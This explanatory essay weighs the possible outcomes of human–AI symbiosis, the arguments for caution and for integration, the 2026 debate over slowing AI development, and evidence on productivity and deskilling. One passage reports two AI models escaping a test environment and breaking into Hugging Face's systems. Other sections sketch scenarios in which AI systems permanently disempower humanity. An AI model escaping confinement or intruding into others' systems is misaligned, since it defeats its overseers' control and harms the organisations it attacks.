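# How human–AI symbiosis could turn out, and how much weight its worst outcomes deserve

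## What is human–AI symbiosis, and how differently could it turn out?

Human–AI symbiosis is a close, lasting relationship in which people and AI systems depend on each other. Some writers expect it to greatly expand what people can think and do, while others expect people to permanently lose control of their future. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described the idea in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), before nearly all of the technology existed and when computers were still too expensive for one person to sit and think with.

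His model was the fig tree and the small wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the tree cannot reproduce without the insect and the insect cannot eat without the tree. He wanted people and computers to become as tightly coupled as that. He did not count as symbiosis machines that merely extend a person's arm or eye, or systems in which engineers try to automate a whole process, fall short, and leave people to do whatever the machine could not.

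He had little evidence that the partnership would be worthwhile, as he admitted. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and calculating. He once had to compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable, then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. If a machine had done all such preparation instantly, he could have done six to seven times as much thinking in a day, though this is an upper limit based on one person's records. It is perhaps more telling that clerical convenience had largely determined which problems he attempted at all.

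Licklider foresaw a partnership in which people would set the goals, "at least in the early years", form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between. He did not think that this arrangement would last for ever, and was willing to concede that in the distant future machines alone would dominate thinking. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves before 1980. By his reckoning, that left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be "10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in human history. Much of the later dispute is about how people fare after they end.

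### What the word leaves open

The fig and the wasp both gain from their symbiosis, but biologists also use the word for relationships that benefit only one partner. Anton de Bary, the German mycologist who popularized the term in the 1870s, used it to mean the persistent living together of unrelated organisms. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* (Bosch, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) gives the three kinds that biologists commonly distinguish by the effect on each partner's fitness, which is roughly its success in surviving and leaving offspring. In mutualism both partners gain, in commensalism one gains and the other is unaffected, and in parasitism one gains at the other's expense. Some biologists long insisted on keeping "symbiosis" for mutualism alone, but that usage has all but disappeared from textbooks, according to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses*. Calling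 the relationship between people and AI a symbiosis therefore means that it is close and lasting, but doesn't specify who benefits.

Whether a symbiosis is harmful or helpful can also change. *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium of the human stomach, raises the risk of peptic ulcers and one kind of stomach cancer but lowers the risk of oesophageal cancer and childhood asthma, so Bosch and colleagues class it as harmful or helpful depending on context. Some lineages of yucca moth descend from pollinators of the yucca plant but have stopped pollinating it, according to *From friend to foe and back* (Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff, 2025). They still lay eggs in its flowers, where the larvae eat the seeds. Even fig wasps include cheats of this sort, as *Multiple Coexisting Species and the First Known Case of a Cheater* notes. Two species never have exactly the same interests, so a mutualism persists,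 according to *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*, only as far as each party gains more by investing in the other than in itself.

These terms need care when applied to AI. A partner gains if it does better than it would have done alone, but nobody can observe how people would have fared without AI. It is also unclear what a machine could gain, since a chatbot has no offspring in the ordinary sense. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, measures an AI system's gain by how far it attains whatever goals its behaviour shows. He adds that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party is really the people who control it. A parasitic chatbot would then be a case of some people living off others through a machine, which is a more familiar problem with more familiar remedies.

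### Four forms of integration

Integration means that people's work, thinking, institutions or bodies come to rely on AI. It takes at least four forms, and any of them can advance without the others.

Working with AI on tasks is the form of symbiosis closest to what Licklider described. A lawyer, for example, has a model draft a contract and then corrects the draft. If the service fails, she can still write the contract herself, more slowly, if she has kept up the skill. People still disagree about what the machine is in this arrangement. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) compares Licklider's view of the computer as a colleague with two rival views. The engineer Douglas Engelbart saw the computer as one component in a larger system for raising human capability, while the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants a "supertool" that is reliable and under human control. The choice matters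 in practice because people expect a colleague to take the initiative, but they expect to be able to switch off a tool.

People also rely on AI for judgement and company. They ask a chatbot whether to leave a job or a marriage, or talk to it in the evening as they would to a friend. The system then helps form the beliefs and wishes they would use to decide whether it is doing them any good. *Position* (2026) describes a "comfort–growth paradox", in which AI systems make things comfortable and easy, but over-reliance on that ease may hold back a person's mental and social growth. It recommends that people hand over other mental labour but keep judgement, responsibility and self-reflection for themselves. This advice is sensible but may be hard to follow, because judgement is what people in doubt would most like to hand over.

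AI could also be joined to the brain more literally, through a brain–computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. Licklider hoped to couple brains and machines very tightly, but the equipment he called for was shared computers, better memory and better programming languages. Some people now expect implants to provide that coupling instead. The inventor Ray Kurzweil goes furthest, predicting that humans and machines will merge completely. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, rejects his forecast as unlikely, partly because nobody knows how to represent common sense in a form that a computer can process.

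Finally, whole economies and states can come to depend on AI, which in turn depends on them for chips, electricity and repair. Once banks, hospitals and ministries run on AI models, even a person who has never opened a chatbot relies on AI. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, points out that a single trained model can now serve as infrastructure for many organisations, so the problem is less how one user controls one machine than how a society governs shared infrastructure. This form of symbiosis is also the hardest to leave. A person can close an account, and a surgeon can in principle remove an implant, but a country whose payments and power grid run on AI cannot shut them down for a year while it learns to run them without AI.

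### Five ways it could turn out

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from about 2012 and 2013 in which experts divided 100% among five possible outcomes of machines reaching human-level intelligence. On average they gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral" and 13% to "on balance bad", which leaves about 18% for existential catastrophe. The answers are too old to use as a forecast now, but the two extremes together received about two fifths of the total, more than people usually give to the extremes when they consider a new technology. Symbiosis needs slightly different categories, because one of its bad outcomes is slow and might not feel bad while it is happening.

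The best outcome in the range is a large and lasting gain. A doctor in a small town diagnoses as well as the best teaching hospital, a research group solves in a month a problem that would once have taken a career, and thirty years later their successors still understand the work well enough to overrule the AI. Working with AI on tasks could lead here if it spread through the whole economy and people kept their skills. Kurzweil would get there by merging people with AI. The writer S. M. Sohn would get there by automating business and then government, until food, energy and goods cost almost nothing. The piece in Communications of the ACM treats Sohn's plan as a plausible route to the subjugation of people by "uncaring machines". Two people can therefore expect the same degree of integration but place the outcome at opposite ends of the range, because they disagree about who will be in charge.

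A modest gain is easier to picture. An accountant finishes the quarter's books on Wednesday instead of Friday. Someone who lives alone feels a little less lonely in the evenings. Task work and everyday companionship with AI both lead to this outcome, in which life otherwise goes on much as before.

Little may also change, because new burdens could offset the benefits. When an office puts its forms online, its own productivity can rise while everyone who deals with it spends an afternoon doing what a clerk used to do. Communications of the ACM describes existing workflow software in roughly these terms. Using AI for tasks could repeat the pattern on a larger scale, and brain links could end up as a medical aid for a few patients. Even if the benefits are small, people may find it hard to walk away. In Chakraborty's mathematical model of people and AI adapting to each other, governance that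 was too weak or too strict could leave the two sides locked into a relationship of weak benefit. The result depends on the equations he chose, but most people have worked with an unpopular computer system that couldn't be replaced.

The slow loss of ability or influence has the most detailed mechanism behind it. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) describes a person who asks a machine for information because that takes less effort than finding it out from the world around him, although the machine is less likely to give a good answer. The machine adapts to him with each exchange, and its guesses come to sound more plausible. Meanwhile, he gets less practice at finding things out for himself, so doing so takes more effort and he asks the machine more often. He can check its answers only against the world, which he has stopped consulting. By the end of the cycle,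 the machine is collecting information through him and he can no longer work well without it, as in a parasitic relationship. This scenario was tested in a simulation where the user's knowledge of a task is simply good or poor, so the test doesn't show how many real users are in this position.

Relying on AI for judgement leads most directly to that kind of loss, but using it carelessly for tasks could also cause it. People can also lose influence through the economy and the state. For example, a woman whose benefit claim a machine has wrongly refused might find no official with the power to make an exception and, after enough years, none who remembers how such decisions used to be made. Some researchers call a widespread loss of this kind gradual disempowerment.

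The worst outcome is irreversible catastrophe. Surveys usually describe it as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. Everybody might die, or people might survive in a world where AI systems run the farms, factories and police for ends that have nothing to do with human welfare, and where nobody can switch them off without also cutting off the food supply. Interdependence of whole economies and states is the form of integration most likely to lead to this outcome, because it gives AI systems control over what people need to survive. Brain links could make matters worse if they gave a hostile system direct access to people's minds. A sufficiently capable and hostile AI might also cause a catastrophe without any symbiosis, in which case integration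 affects only how exposed people are.

### Terms for weighing the outcomes

In the study of decisions, "risk" means a situation in which people know the possible outcomes and have sound probabilities for them. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers any danger. An insurer with records of a million drivers faces risk in this sense when it prices a policy for another driver.

Deep uncertainty means that the probabilities, and perhaps even the possible outcomes, are unknown or in dispute. A couple choosing a town to raise children in faces it, because nobody knows what work the town will offer in thirty years. The chance of an AI catastrophe is also deeply uncertain. When the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction or disempowerment in 2023, the median answer was 5%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in late 2024 the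 median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, though only about a tenth of those invited replied. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median between 40 and 60% among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who answered an adapted version of the question. They had chosen to attend, so a high figure is unsurprising, but there is no record of past cases to show which group is closer to the truth.

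The tail of a range of outcomes is its extreme end, where outcomes are unlikely but have very large effects, such as a flood that destroys a bridge one winter in two hundred. Licklider wanted people in the partnership partly to handle such cases, and noted that the combined probability of many very unlikely events can be too large to neglect. For example, if a thousand independent faults each have a one in ten thousand chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 10%.

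An outcome is irreversible if nobody can undo it afterwards, as when a fire destroys the only copy of a family photograph. A relationship can also be lost this way, as a model by Jäger and colleagues shows. In the model, one species, the host, interacts with its partner at a frequency of $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where $\beta$ is the net benefit of an encounter to the host and $\alpha$ measures how well the host discriminates between good and bad partners. When $\alpha$ is zero, the host treats all partners alike. Discriminating is a burden on the host and giving service is a burden on the partner, so selection favours helpful partners only where the host would interact less with bad ones. If either burden gradually rises above a threshold, the mutualism breaks down into antagonism, and reducing the burden again does not restore it. The model concerns species evolving over generations, so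 it is only an analogy for AI. It suggests, though, that people who stop checking a system's work because checking has become tedious may not regain the beneficial relationship they had with it just because checking becomes easy again.

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning £50 has an expected value of 50p, so it is a poor buy at £1. Applying this calculation to the five outcomes of symbiosis requires a probability and a value for each, and both are hardest to estimate for catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would be ten thousand times as bad as a modest gain would be good. At a probability of one in a hundred thousand, its expected harm would be a tenth the size of that gain. At one in a thousand, it would be ten times the size, and nobody has the evidence to tell those two probabilities apart.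 Some people therefore prefer rules that don't depend on this calculation, such as the precautionary principle, under which serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved it.

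## How are the cases for integration and for caution usually put?

People rarely set out their full reasoning about AI. They sign open letters of a few sentences, give interviews or answer a reporter's question in passing, and their audience has to infer the rest. The cases for caution and for integration have nearly the same form when written out step by step.

### The case for caution

1. The possible outcomes of living ever more closely with advanced AI include an irreversible catastrophe.
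2. Nobody knows how probable the catastrophe is, but its probability is not negligible.
3. Protective steps are available at a tolerable cost.
4. So the worst outcomes should weigh more in decisions than a best guess at their probability would give them.

*Big bang, low bar* defends attention to AI catastrophe against an editorial in Nature. Its title summarizes the argument that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. An expected value already gives more weight to larger harms, but the conclusion above goes further. It also requires assuming that, where nobody knows the probability, guessing too low is worse than guessing too high, presumably because nobody can correct a mistake that ends in extinction.

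To show that a catastrophe is possible, someone has to describe how it could happen. Nielsen, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), gives the example of the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, who explained the atomic bomb to President Roosevelt by telling him which materials would undergo fission and how this would produce an explosion. Real incidents can support some of the steps in such a description. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The break-in is good evidence that AI systems can escape confinement, but much weaker evidence that people could not stop them, since Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion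 on its own.

It is harder to show that the probability is more than negligible. Nielsen gives three reasons why the usual kind of evidence is missing. If people can already describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing argument would lead people to act and so prevent what it predicted. And people who can think of a detailed route are reluctant to publish it. These explanations are fair, but they would hold equally well if the danger were imaginary, so the lack of evidence does not support the premise. Whether a probability is negligible also depends on what must be given up to guard against it. A one in a million chance of catastrophe might justify an afternoon's extra testing but not the loss of a decade of medical research.

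Advocates of caution who say the losses would be tolerable therefore need figures for what each step would delay or prevent, and for who would bear those losses. They also need evidence that the step would reduce the danger, which they tend to pass over.

### The case for integration

1. Superhuman AI is coming.
2. People who face it unaided will fall behind.
3. Closer integration with AI improves their prospects.
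4. So refusing integration is the greater risk.

"Superhuman AI is coming" combines two claims. The first is that engineers will soon know how to build it, and test results and trends in AI performance provide evidence on that. The second is that nobody will stop them, which depends on what companies and governments decide. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second.

It also matters whether people would fall behind other people who use AI or behind AI itself. A translator who loses work to translators who use AI can catch up by using it too, but if her clients have stopped hiring translators, getting better at using AI won't bring them back. Even in the first case, her advantage may disappear once all her competitors use it. To judge the case for integration, we need to compare people who rely on AI heavily with people who rely on it lightly, over several years and in trades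 where most of their rivals have already adopted it. A study of early adopters would make integration look better than it is.

Whether closer integration improves people's prospects depends on the form it takes, and a single form can both help and harm. Nielsen notes that brain–computer interfaces might help people against an AI that had escaped control, but might also create new opportunities for misuse.

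The conclusion is also a precautionary argument, that people should act early because waiting could be disastrous and irreversible, leaving them helpless or obsolete. Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, gave an extreme version in 2016 when he said that "a merge is our best scenario", as Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* recounts. If both arguments rest on precaution, someone still has to compare the two catastrophes, because precaution alone cannot decide between the arguments. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to precaution for this reason.

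### Pacing and brakes in 2026

Both arguments appeared in public in the summer and autumn of 2026, in a dispute about how fast companies should develop AI. How closely people should live with AI is a separate question, though slower development would give people more time to decide.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI could bring a "dramatically better future", but that companies might be close to automating AI research, with a "real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a joint slowdown in case it is needed, though they did not ask anybody to slow down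 yet.

This restraint makes it much easier to defend the claim that the burden is tolerable, because building the tools is far less burdensome than using them. It also leaves the harder question for later. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, said he did not know "whether or when" a slowdown might be necessary, only that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his comment and a count of signatures by company. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the letter is strong evidence of worry among senior people, though little can be inferred from it about the thousands of their colleagues who did not sign.

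The signatories also may not have agreed on what they were worried about. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" would make ordinary readers think of present troubles such as the Hugging Face break-in, while many signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks the drafters were right to make it so, because it let people with different fears sign the same text. The number of signatures therefore does not show how many insiders expect a catastrophe.

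President Trump took the other side. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared the warnings about AI with warnings about global warming, which he also calls a hoax, and said that people were "supposed to be dead now". This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction that living people remember was either false or early.

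Trump's positive argument was about China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he had said two weeks before, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Around the same time, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that hurried regulation would lose the race to China and threaten every American. This argument has the same form as the case for integration, but with the nation in place of the individual: powerful AI is coming, a country that holds back will fall behind, so holding back is the greater risk. The probability of the feared outcome is again unknown. Trump dismissed an AI takeover as one of the "things that won't happen", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), but he gave no evidence that a slower United States would lose, and did not say what losing would mean. Some advocates of caution dismiss the dangers of their own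 position just as quickly. For example, thezvi responds with a few lines of mockery to people who fear that international control of AI would lead to tyranny.

Trump's refusal was less complete than his language suggested. On the day he rejected brakes on AI, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

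### What the usual wordings leave out

Both sides do much of their persuading with a few phrases and comparisons. Each one makes a reasonable point but omits something the listener needs to know.

People who say that a catastrophe "cannot be ruled out" are claiming only that it is possible, and very little can be ruled out. Nielsen considers a cheap recipe for creating a black hole on the Earth's surface logically possible but implausible, whereas he finds it plausible that somebody could one day make destructive self-replicating machines. The phrase applies to both, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to prepare for. Stronger words can be just as vague. MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI* reports a poll, published by Politico in late September 2026, in which two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI could destroy humanity. One respondent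 may have meant 1% and another 30%. Lawmakers behind several state AI safety laws went further in a letter of 4 September on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), calling coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. A reader could accept that the catastrophe is possible and still want to see what other ways the lawmakers had considered.

Advocates of integration often argue instead that it is inevitable. Altman said in 2016 that "the merge has begun". In an open letter excerpted in Briefly's *AI Open Letter*, Amazon employees list "sink or swim" and "work with it or be replaced" as slogans they hear at work. Such phrases make the arrival of AI sound beyond anyone's control, although a manager who tells staff to use AI or be replaced is the person who would replace them. They also set the baseline against which people measure gains and losses. If AI is coming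 regardless, refusing it looks like a loss. An open letter of March 2023, copied on the Longterm Wiki, started from the opposite baseline, saying that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident" of good effects and manageable risks. On that view the present situation is the default, and developers have to justify departing from it. People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about which side has the burden of proof.

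People also compare caution to insurance. "Pacing the Frontier" uses a related idea when it asks for "the option to buy time". A householder with fire insurance pays a small, known premium and receives money to rebuild after a fire. But nobody can set a fair premium for an AI catastrophe, and after extinction nobody would be left to receive a payout. A fire door is a closer comparison, because it is useful only if it stops the fire.

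Russian roulette is a harsher comparison. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers gives a known one-in-six chance of death, and the player gains nothing except perhaps a bet, whereas AI offers large benefits at odds that nobody knows. An important difference is that the player risks his own life, while AI developers put at risk billions of people who never agreed to it. Soares prefers to compare AI to a bridge. He argued in July 2026 that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% chance or a 90% chance of destroying civilization, the authorities would close it at once. They probably would, but anyone who stops developing AI has to worry that a rival will continue, and a city closing its own bridge does not have that problem.

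The best-known comparison comes from the Statement on AI Risk of 30 May 2023, a single sentence whose signatories held that preventing human extinction through AI should be "a global priority", alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that, according to a preamble, people found it difficult to voice their gravest concerns and a short text might help. The statement's brevity also made it easy to misread, and even its publisher did so. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about its size, but the signatories had only ranked it among the world's priorities.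 Pandemics have killed people throughout history, and nuclear warheads exist and can be counted. Extinction through AI has no such record, so although the comparison can justify paying attention to the risk, it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

People on both sides often describe only two possible futures, though most possible outcomes lie in between. In 2016 Altman expected our descendants to "conquer the galaxy or extinguish consciousness in the universe forever". Trump said on 29 September 2026 that AI would produce a winner and a loser and that "you're probably not going to have a second place", as Mint's *Trump's AI game plan* reports. If everything is at stake, almost any measure seems justified, whether a pause or a race. On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments to prepare for an economic transformation that could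 be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026). In such a transformation, a family could lose its income even if humanity survives and its country wins the AI race. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that superintelligence is easy to talk about because it makes for vivid stories, which does not mean that it is the greatest risk.

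### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Critics make the more practical complaint that talk of speculative dangers such as extinction could draw attention away from biased decisions, misinformation and other harms AI already causes. Nature's editors told people in 2023 to stop discussing an AI doomsday for this reason.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. They assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether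 AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop.

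The results count against the idea that the more people fear extinction, the less they can worry about everything else. They do not fully answer the critics, however. Five headlines in one survey are far less exposure than years of news coverage, and the critics also worry about newspapers, research funders and ministers, who have limited space, money and time. A minister with one AI bill to pass may have to choose between dangers even if voters can worry about both. Hoes herself was cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

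In a newer preprint, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect so large an event with their own lives. Their message tests suggest that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work for campaigning, communications and policy organizations, so they have a professional interest in what mobilizes the public. Mobilizing people does not make a message more accurate, but the finding fits the ratings Hoes and Gilardi collected, which showed that people already worry more about harms they can picture happening to them.

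## Does working with AI make people more capable or less?

The case for integration depends on people doing better with AI than without it, and they usually do while they are using it. Experimental results are less encouraging about how much people still add to what the AI can do alone, and about what they can do when they have to work without it.

### Is a pair better than either partner alone?

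Suppose a doctor reads scans with the help of an AI system. Researchers can compare her results with what she or the system achieves alone. The system has helped her if she does better than she would alone, even if she doesn't do better than the system. If the two together do better than either alone, each has contributed something the other lacked. Researchers call this synergy, and it is what Licklider hoped for.

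*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared human–AI pairs with the better partner working alone, using 370 measured effects from over 100 experiments. It put the different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On average, the pairs did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Pairs did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results also varied with the type of task.

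Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, code or images, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. In its October 2026 count of 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the effects came with a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The margins of error for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the shortfall may not have grown, but there is no sign that newer AI has closed it.

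People working with AI can do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. In an invented example, a doctor reads 75 of 100 scans correctly on her own, and the AI reads 90 correctly. When they work together, she overrules the AI 15 times, correcting five of its mistakes but replacing ten right answers with wrong ones. Together they get 85 right, ten more than she would have alone and five fewer than the AI. To beat the AI, she would have to know when it was likely to be wrong, which is hard for someone who is worse at the task.

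Pairs did better when the person and the AI took different parts of the job. A doctor might talk to the patient while the AI reads the scan. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that this finding is exploratory, because experiments with divided work may have differed from the rest in other ways. Results also varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any one occupation. The analysis included only peer-reviewed work, so it probably says little about the newest models. The researchers checked their AI agents on only 30 papers at each stage.

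Chess shows how a partnership between people and computers can stop being useful. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov began promoting games in which each player could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in which position, and for some years that skill mattered more than being good at chess. Then the programs became so strong that a person who overruled one usually made the move worse. Nobody can name the year when people stopped helping, because the evidence consists of game records and players' opinions, but Licklider's guess of fifteen useful years was roughly right for chess.

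In most jobs that moment would be harder to recognize. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, but in a hospital someone also has to decide what counts as a good result, and a person might still contribute to that decision after the AI has become better at every other step. People still play chess against each other because spectators care which person wins, but few customers care in that way about who does their accounts.

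### More code, but how much more software?

Laboratory tasks last about an hour, but employers care about what a team produces over a year. The best records come from programming, where people adopted AI early and the tools log nearly everything.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review and then added to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Part of that increase reflects other changes at the company. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with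 colleagues' output in the same months, the factor fell to 1.46.

Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of roughly 14 to 18%, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers gained about 12% when they first adopted AI, and most of the rest came with continued use. However, productive developers also use AI more, which would create some of the same pattern. The company set no limit on spending, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect. The company's monthly bill for one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

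The extra work seems to have been real. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people were not just cutting the same work into smaller pieces, and additional working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But somebody had to check it all, and each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Only 21% received a written comment from a person, down from 39%.

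In Licklider's division of labour, people judge the results, but people at this company judged them less closely as the machines wrote more code. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring. However, that share doesn't count faults nobody has noticed yet, or show whether any employee understands the code well enough to repair it when something breaks.

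A merged pull request also still has to become part of a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced these later stages with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. But the developers worked on only 50% more projects and issued only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can use. Demirer described to MIT Sloan reports of developers doing a day's work in minutes. Such a report could be true without users getting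 the product much sooner.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage, $X$, with human effort, $H$. A simplified version with equal weights gives the output of one stage as

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Their estimates fit $\varepsilon = 0.25$, so $\rho$ is −3. If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1 and people work no harder, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Different weights would move this ceiling without removing it. Handing the later stages to AI as well could raise it, and the company that automated its code reviews had begun to do so.

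Customers may be another bottleneck. Developers have released more new apps since mid-2025, with the sharpest increases on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that firms write for their own use, where a small improvement could be valuable even if the public never sees it.

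### Losing a skill and never learning it

A person who gets more done with AI may be less able to manage without it. They could lose a skill, or fail to learn one they otherwise would have. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres before and after they introduced such a system, counting only procedures done without it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that a change in the mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could also explain the drop, because the study did not randomly assign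 procedures to the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients at the start, 39.5% with AI, and 36.3% after it was removed. The last figure was no real change from the start once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout.

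The two studies' results differ less than their headlines do. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. A modest loss of skill could explain both results. The AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so it is also possible that they never relied on it and therefore lost little or no skill.

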